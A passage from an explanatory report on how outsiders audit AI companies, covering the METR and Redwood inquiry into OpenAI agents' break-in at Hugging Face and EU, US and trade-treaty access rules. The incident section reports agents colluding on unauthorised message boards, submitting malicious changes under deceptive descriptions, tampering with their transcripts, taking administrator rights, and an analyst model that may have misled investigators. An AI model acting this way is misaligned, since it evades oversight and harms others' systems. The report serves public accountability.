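4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to hide their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the benchmark itself contribute to the behaviour?

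OpenAI asked for the last question. The others resemble questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. METR had also proposed asking whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training, but the inquiry did not cover these questions. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The inquiry also did not cover a later break-in, between July 13 and 19, in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure.

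The investigators still learned something about the wider pattern from several OpenAI researchers, who told them that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The report mentions this in a footnote. An evaluator who only received files would probably not have heard it.

### Was the evidence complete?

On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They said in their draft reports that this was too few. OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. If the work had ended after the two days planned, the report would have been based on a small sample that the company had picked.

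The investigators then tested whether the larger set was complete. They drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. If the set had included the agents behind only half the messages, about 50 of those searches would have failed. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Some transcripts had gaps, so the set contained a little over 90% of the activity.

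Comparing two sets of records is a good way to check a company's disclosure, because the company would have to falsify both consistently. But both sets came from OpenAI, and the investigators couldn't search its systems themselves. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, agents had administrator rights on machines that ran it and could have deleted messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that deletions had made much difference but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI told them the transcripts were unredacted, and they found no sign of redactions. In the terms of Brundage and colleagues, this check provides noticeably more assurance than taking the company's word, but much less than is needed to rule out deception.

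The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, or roughly 90, an agent had made it look as though it ran a different command. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but successful tampering on a larger scale might have left no trace.

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at two million tokens each, which is probably an underestimate, one person reading full-time would need about 65 years to read them all. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One agent missed a large amount of data when drawing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

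The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with an innocent description, and Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that Sol had lied to them. A model from another developer might have been safer, but using one would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor.

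The investigators couldn't prompt the main model in the attack, which OpenAI had never released. Goyal and colleagues criticise this restriction, along with the short visits, the fixed questions and OpenAI's right to redact. They note that the investigation was the only outside one into the breach. OpenAI explained that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That is a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could rerun the situation with one detail changed, for example with only solvable tasks, to find out what had triggered the behaviour.

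OpenAI cut much less than Anthropic did. The investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. It limited them to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report, so they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators revised its emphasis and tone as well as its facts.

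The public still learned a great deal from the outside report that OpenAI's own had left out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read both closely, found that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and left the main questions unanswered. His post *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) presents the number of agents, their division of labour and their readiness to help each other to their own detriment as among the outside report's most striking findings. OpenAI had all of this in its records and had been free to publish it.

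### Companies choose their auditors

Gyges doubts that METR can be independent of Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) raise a more general problem in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*. The companies that make and sell AI also do much to design and promote the methods for evaluating it, and they use the results in marketing and in arguments about regulation.

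METR's record is the best answer to the worry that confidentiality terms make evaluators afraid to criticize their hosts. In May 2026, it reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected in particular to a staff survey that had too few respondents and badly framed questions. Anthropic then gave METR more access. An evaluator that was afraid of its host probably would not have written that review, or said in November that the public had received a rosier account than the private one.

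But METR also admits that it needs the companies' goodwill. In the Hugging Face report, the investigators wrote that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. This worry influenced their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR designed an earlier pilot with several companies partly to keep good relations, for instance by letting participants leave without a public announcement. If companies leave silently, the remaining ones could look typical when the worst ones may have left.

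So the greater danger is probably that METR will ask for a little less, or word a finding more gently, to be sure of another invitation, rather than that it will say something false. Brundage and colleagues propose new ways of paying for audits, and standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Companies could still refuse an audit altogether unless audits became compulsory, as legislators have proposed.

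### Secrets that are also evidence

A person with knowledge of past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that the information a company considers a crucial secret can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. METR's two reports suggest that the overlap depends on the subject. To show how AI speeds up research at Anthropic, METR would have had to describe the methods that a rival would most like to copy. An account of what agents wrote to each other on a message board reveals much less, and OpenAI let METR publish most of it.

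Publishing a statement about the redactions partly solves the problem. A reader of the Anthropic assessment at least knows that the main evidence is missing and that METR thinks this evidence supports the conclusion. METR can't always provide this much. In its spring report, METR itself decided which redactions were relevant enough to mention, and it did not mention the removal of some interesting details that supported its main claims.

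A better remedy would be to let someone else read the full version, which could include a regulator under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues. A government official who saw the full assessment of Anthropic could judge whether the secrets were really commercial, without disclosing them to competitors. Britain's oversight board for Huawei worked somewhat like this.

### Few people inside, and nobody to check them

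Six people at Anthropic and three at OpenAI is few compared with the Huawei centre, which had about 40 staff to look at one company's products. Narrow expertise is probably a bigger problem than workload. Three volunteers with the right specialism found the Swiss voting flaw, but specialists can't volunteer to join METR's team at Anthropic.

On the other hand, volunteers outside OpenAI could not have found the agents' message board, however many of them there were. Goyal and colleagues describe a range of arrangements, from a few embedded evaluators with deep access to many outside auditors with less access and more independence. A company could use both kinds of evaluator. In their lie-detection experiment, auditors who saw a single layer of a model's activations got most of the benefit of seeing every layer, so companies might be able to give many more outsiders useful access without handing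 over model weights.

Readers also can't repeat an embedded evaluator's work. If METR made a mistake in its estimate for Anthropic, outsiders could spot it only in the part that relies on public benchmarks. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack published their methods and were frank about their errors, which makes their report easier to trust, but nobody without the transcripts can find an error they missed.

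Brookings' slogan that access is not evidence applies here. An evaluator can have full access to a company's offices and systems and still come away with only an impression from 15 interviews. The check on the 100 messages was stronger evidence, because it could have come out badly for OpenAI and another team with the same files could repeat it. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the Anthropic arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

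An evaluation can be repeated privately. A company could keep the transcripts, the data and the evaluators' code, and let a second team try to reproduce the result under the same confidentiality terms. This would cost more and expose the secrets to a few more people, but it would show whether a team with different ties and habits interprets the evidence the same way. OpenAI could start with the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has encrypted the model rather than deleting it, so a later team could still ask it the questions that METR's team could not.

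## What can regulators demand to see?

Because Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators access voluntarily, they could set the terms. A regulator with legal powers can demand access from an unwilling company. The European Union's laws mostly compel selective disclosure, in which a company shows its secrets to officials who must keep them confidential. The American state laws make companies describe their own safety work but give officials little power to check the description.

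### High-risk systems in Europe

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to high-risk systems, which it lists by use, such as hiring, credit and policing. The hospital assistant from the earlier example would probably count as high-risk, because the list includes software for triaging emergency patients.

National market surveillance authorities, which also police the safety of other products, enforce most of these rules. The text on the European Commission's *Article 74* page gives them access in two stages:

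1. The provider must give the authority full access to its documentation and to the data it used to train, validate and test the system, as far as the authority needs them for its work. The authority can look at the data remotely.
2. The authority can get the source code only if it gives reasons and meets two conditions. It must need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and it must already have tried tests and checks based on the data and documents, or found them insufficient.

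Suppose nurses complain to the authority that the assistant rates chest pain as less serious in women. The authority could demand the 20,000 notes the hospital used for fine-tuning and run the paired test described earlier, and it might never need the code. Examining data and test results before code works fairly well for machine learning, since a fair model and a biased one can share the same training code. It works less well for faults in filters or serving software, because an inspector may have to read the code to find them.

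If the hospital built its assistant on a closed model, it can't hand over information that only the vendor has. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, an authority that can't proceed without that information can ask the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office must supply whatever information it considers relevant, and must do so within 30 days.

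None of this helps the nurses yet, because an authority can demand source code only to check the high-risk requirements and has practically no use for that power until they apply. In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed those requirements, which would have applied from August. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into other products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies.

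The Omnibus also made the AI Office solely responsible, with some exceptions, for supervising systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, which should cover ChatGPT and Claude, and for supervising AI built into very large online platforms, such as X's feed. According to Digital Policy Alert, these powers apply from August 2, 2026.

The new *Article 75a* sets out the AI Office's powers over such systems. The Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and record their answers. It can order the company to explain its system and to keep documents. It can also ask for information through a "simple request" or a formal decision. A company may decline a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. Under a formal decision, the company can also be fined for an incomplete answer. Questioning staff matters because, as the Hugging Face investigators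 found, some of the most useful facts are not in any file a company thinks to send.

### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

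The AI Office normally starts by asking for documents. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can evaluate the model itself if the documents don't settle whether the developer has complied, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can use outside experts and demand access through an interface "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

That wording left open whether the AI Office could demand the weights. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted on July 20, says that it can. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, access may cover the weights, the source code and the machines that host the model. Evaluators may also inspect and change the model's internal state while they use it, and they may get every level of access the company's employees have. This is white-box access, plus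 some of the outside-the-box access that METR negotiated with Anthropic.

The Commission can also order the company to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. In the double-blind test of Gemini, the evaluators needed an enclave to hide their questions from Google. A legal order is simpler, but the Commission would have to trust the company to obey it or find a way to check that it had.

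The Commission must also consider whether an expert has had a contract with the company under evaluation, or with any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence, but the most experienced evaluators all have such contracts. METR and Apollo Research, for example, both have agreements with OpenAI. Such ties don't automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission will have to choose between experience and independence.

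Officials and experts must keep what they learn confidential. Article 78 of the Act explicitly protects trade secrets and source code, and requires authorities to request only what they strictly need and to delete it when finished. Article 92 does not require the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation, so the public may learn only whether the Commission took action.

### How far the Commission has gone

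The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in Europe, writes that supervision until then had been very cooperative. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright.

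The AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already sent documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In a later set of questions, summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

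*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on December 6 and that formal proceedings could open that month.

So far, the Commission has asked for information, and there is no sign that it has ordered access to a model's weights or code. It did get access to Anthropic's most powerful model, Euronews reported in September (*The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026), but nothing suggests that it used Article 92 to do so. A Commission spokesman had meanwhile reminded companies that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

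In an open letter that Uuk describes, three AI policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They object that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results independently. The complaint is fair, because the regime has relied on letters, though four months is not long for a new regulator.

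### Models that nobody has released

The AI Act may not cover the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing it in-house. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, calls this a structural gap. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises doubt about whether the Act applies.

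The Commission has some ways around the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and if OpenAI was offering Sol in Europe, the Commission could ask how OpenAI had assessed and contained Sol's risks. It could also argue that a company with weak controls on its test models probably has weak controls on the models it sells. But a company that keeps a dangerous model for internal use only could reasonably argue that these rules don't apply. Auditors have few other ways to learn about such a model, since outsiders can't send it prompts.

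### Lighter duties for open models

The AI Act exempts developers of some open models from part of its paperwork. A developer qualifies if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and use. Qualifying developers don't have to prepare the technical documentation for the AI Office or the separate documentation for companies that build on the model. Those outside the EU also don't need a representative there.

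The Act's preamble gives two reasons: open models help research and innovation, and publishing the weights and the other information already makes a model fairly transparent. According to the preamble, publishing these still reveals little about the training data, so developers of open models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their data.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which probably include the strongest open-weight models. An open licence also does not exempt a high-risk system, such as the hospital's assistant, from the high-risk rules. A model like Kimi K3 might not qualify anyway, because its licence has restrictions. Developers of smaller models with truly open licences benefit most.

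The exemption waives the documentation for developers who publish their weights, but an auditor can't tell from the weights how the developer filtered the data or which safety tests the model failed. The AI Office can still ask an exempt developer for this information, but the developer may never have written it down. Olmo and Apertus show that a developer can publish both the weights and the documentation.

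Fryc (2025), in *Comments for NIST’s “Zero Draft” on Testing, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation*, told the American standards agency that sufficiently open models should be exempt from audit requirements. Fryc would judge openness by the Open Source Initiative's criteria, and argues that open models allow the highest level of accountability because any researcher can study them. For closed models, Fryc would give auditors black-box access and the training data, but not the training procedure or the architecture.

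The second proposal is close to the first stage of Article 74. The first proposal depends on somebody choosing to look. The Heartbleed bug sat in OpenSSL's public code for two years before it was discovered, and although anyone could have read the code, nobody had a duty to. A law could accept a published audit by an outsider in place of a compulsory one, which would reward openness without treating it as an audit.

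### Platforms under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms, and its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines, including X, that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must give access to three kinds of outsiders.

The Commission can require a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms, including the ones that recommend posts. It can also inspect offices, order access to databases and algorithms, and bring in its own experts.

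Auditors check every year whether the platform complies with the law. The platform chooses and pays them, but it must give them all relevant data, let them into its premises and answer their questions. They may not have sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous year, and their fee may not depend on the result. The platform must publish the report but can remove confidential passages if the authorities get the full text.

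**Researchers** can apply for data the platform doesn't publish to study systemic risks in the EU, such as effects on elections or mental health. A national regulator checks that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data safe. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it must propose another way of providing the data. Researchers must publish their results free of charge. This part of the law came into use only in late October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect.

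The Commission has already used its powers on X. In January 2025, it ordered the company to hand over internal documents about its recommender system and recent changes to it, and to preserve documents about later changes. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. In January 2026, it extended its investigation to X's switch to a recommender based on Grok.

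The Commission can demand everything that X left out of its code releases, including the live model. It could also use X's own records to compare the feed before and after a change, which Lazzaroni could not do from the January code. But the public would see only what the Commission chose to include in a published decision.

The researcher route best combines access with publication, because the company doesn't choose the researchers and they must publish their findings. But they get data about a platform's effects, and the law gives them no general right to read its code or weights. These rules cover a chatbot only if the Commission classifies it as a very large platform or search engine.

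### What American law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American law written specifically for the developers of the most capable models. Most of its duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must:

- publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks
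- publish a report with each new model that summarises their risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them
- send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury

A company may cut trade secrets from what it publishes, but it has to describe and justify the cuts as far as it can, and keep the full version for five years. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish certain employees for reporting serious dangers.

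The company writes all of this information about itself. SB 53 gives inspectors no right to run the model and doesn't require the company to admit an auditor. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. But California's internal-use summaries cover models a company has never released, which the AI Act may miss.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. Goyal and colleagues note that the breach of Hugging Face did not have to be reported, because the law defines critical incidents in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. OpenAI's agents broke in during an evaluation.

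New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows California's approach but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to receive the reports. Companies do not have to comply until January 1, 2027.

Huxiu also describes an Illinois act that lists model development among the activities it regulates, although the main disclosure duties begin only when a company deploys the model. It mentions annual third-party audits among the new state requirements, and these presumably come from Illinois, since California's law doesn't require them.

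In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) argue that the government should require audits. Professional auditors would examine the data, the model and its use, following set standards under government oversight. In their example, an insurance company's AI charges higher premiums in certain parts of a town. Outside tests reveal the pattern, but the auditor needs access to the company's systems to find the cause, which is old data from when many young drivers lived there. O'Neil would leave finding the cause to someone else, but a regulator that has to order a remedy needs somebody to do it.

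Several bills in Congress would create federal duties. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill from July 2026, would set federal rules on evaluators' access, which California's SB 53 does not do at the state level. In September, Senators Schatz and Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, as Mills reports. At that rate, a single 90-day violation could cost $22.5 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

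Neither bill is law. Each will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

The table compares the laws in force with New York's.

| Law | Who may look | What they may see | When | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | Documents and data, then source code as a last resort | Requirements apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Basic details of many systems in an EU database |
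| AI Act, general-purpose models | The AI Office and experts it appoints | Documents, then the model, if necessary with weights, code and employee-level access | Since August 2026 | The developer's summary of its training data |
| Digital Services Act | The Commission | Data, premises and explanations of algorithms | Since August 2023 for the first platforms | The Commission's published decisions |
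| Digital Services Act | Auditors the platform hires | All relevant data and premises | Every year | Audit reports, with confidential parts removed |
| Digital Services Act | Approved researchers | Data needed to study systemic risks | Since October 2025 | The researchers' results |
| SB 53 (California) | State officials, who mostly receive reports | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks | Since January 2026 | Safety frameworks and reports on new models, with redactions |
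| RAISE Act (New York) | State officials, who mostly receive reports | Incident reports and safety disclosures | From January 2027 | Safety frameworks, with redactions |

### Trade treaties that protect source code

Some governments have promised in trade treaties not to demand source code in certain circumstances. Companies wanted this protection mainly because they feared that countries such as China would require them to hand over their code before they could sell there, and then pass it to local competitors.

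The Pacific trade agreement CPTPP, whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, bars member governments from requiring access to source code as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software. The rule protects only mass-market software whose owner is from another member country, and it excludes software for critical infrastructure. A government may still require a company to change its code to comply with the law.

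The USMCA, between the United States, Mexico and Canada, has a broader rule that also protects "an algorithm expressed in that source code" and isn't limited to mass-market software. But it has an exception for regulators and courts, which may require a company to hand over code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination", an enforcement action or a court case. They must protect the code against unauthorised disclosure.

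Suppose Canada wanted to inspect the code of every emergency triage system before any hospital could buy it, and an American company made one of them. The USMCA would apply because both countries belong to it, but the CPTPP would not protect the company because the United States is not a member.

Critics, including consumer and digital-rights groups, read the word "specific" narrowly. On their reading, Canada could demand one product's code after a complaint but could not routinely check every product before sale, so it would have to wait until the software had harmed somebody. They also point out that the exception covers only regulators and courts, so Canada could not require companies to publish their code, or give independent researchers access to it, as a condition of sale. The CPTPP worries them more because its source-code article has no such exception for regulators. That article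 lets a regulator order a company to change its code, but it's hard to know what to change without seeing the code.

Defenders answer that inspecting one product counts as a specific inspection, even if the regulator also inspects others. They also note that the rules apply only when a government demands code as a condition of market access. A government can still require tests, documents and incident reports, and both treaties have general exceptions for purposes such as protecting national security and health.

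The defenders are probably right that the treaties don't restrict most current AI regulation. SB 53 doesn't require companies to hand over code, and Article 74 fits the USMCA's exception quite well, although the EU belongs to neither treaty. British inspection of Huawei's code would not violate the CPTPP, since China is not a member and phone networks are critical infrastructure. The critics have the better argument about a law requiring every company to open its code before selling anything, which is close to what the strictest supporters of openness want.

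The American government came to share some of the critics' concern. In October 2023, it stopped supporting a source-code rule in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying that Congress needed room to decide how to regulate technology companies. The text negotiators published the following year left the rule out. The source-code rule in the USMCA stayed in place.

Neither treaty specifies whether a model's weights count as source code. On an ordinary reading they do not, because no programmer wrote them as instructions. Training data is even harder to describe as code. If that reading is right, a government could demand the weights and training data of a foreign company's model before sale without breaking these clauses, but it could not demand the training script.
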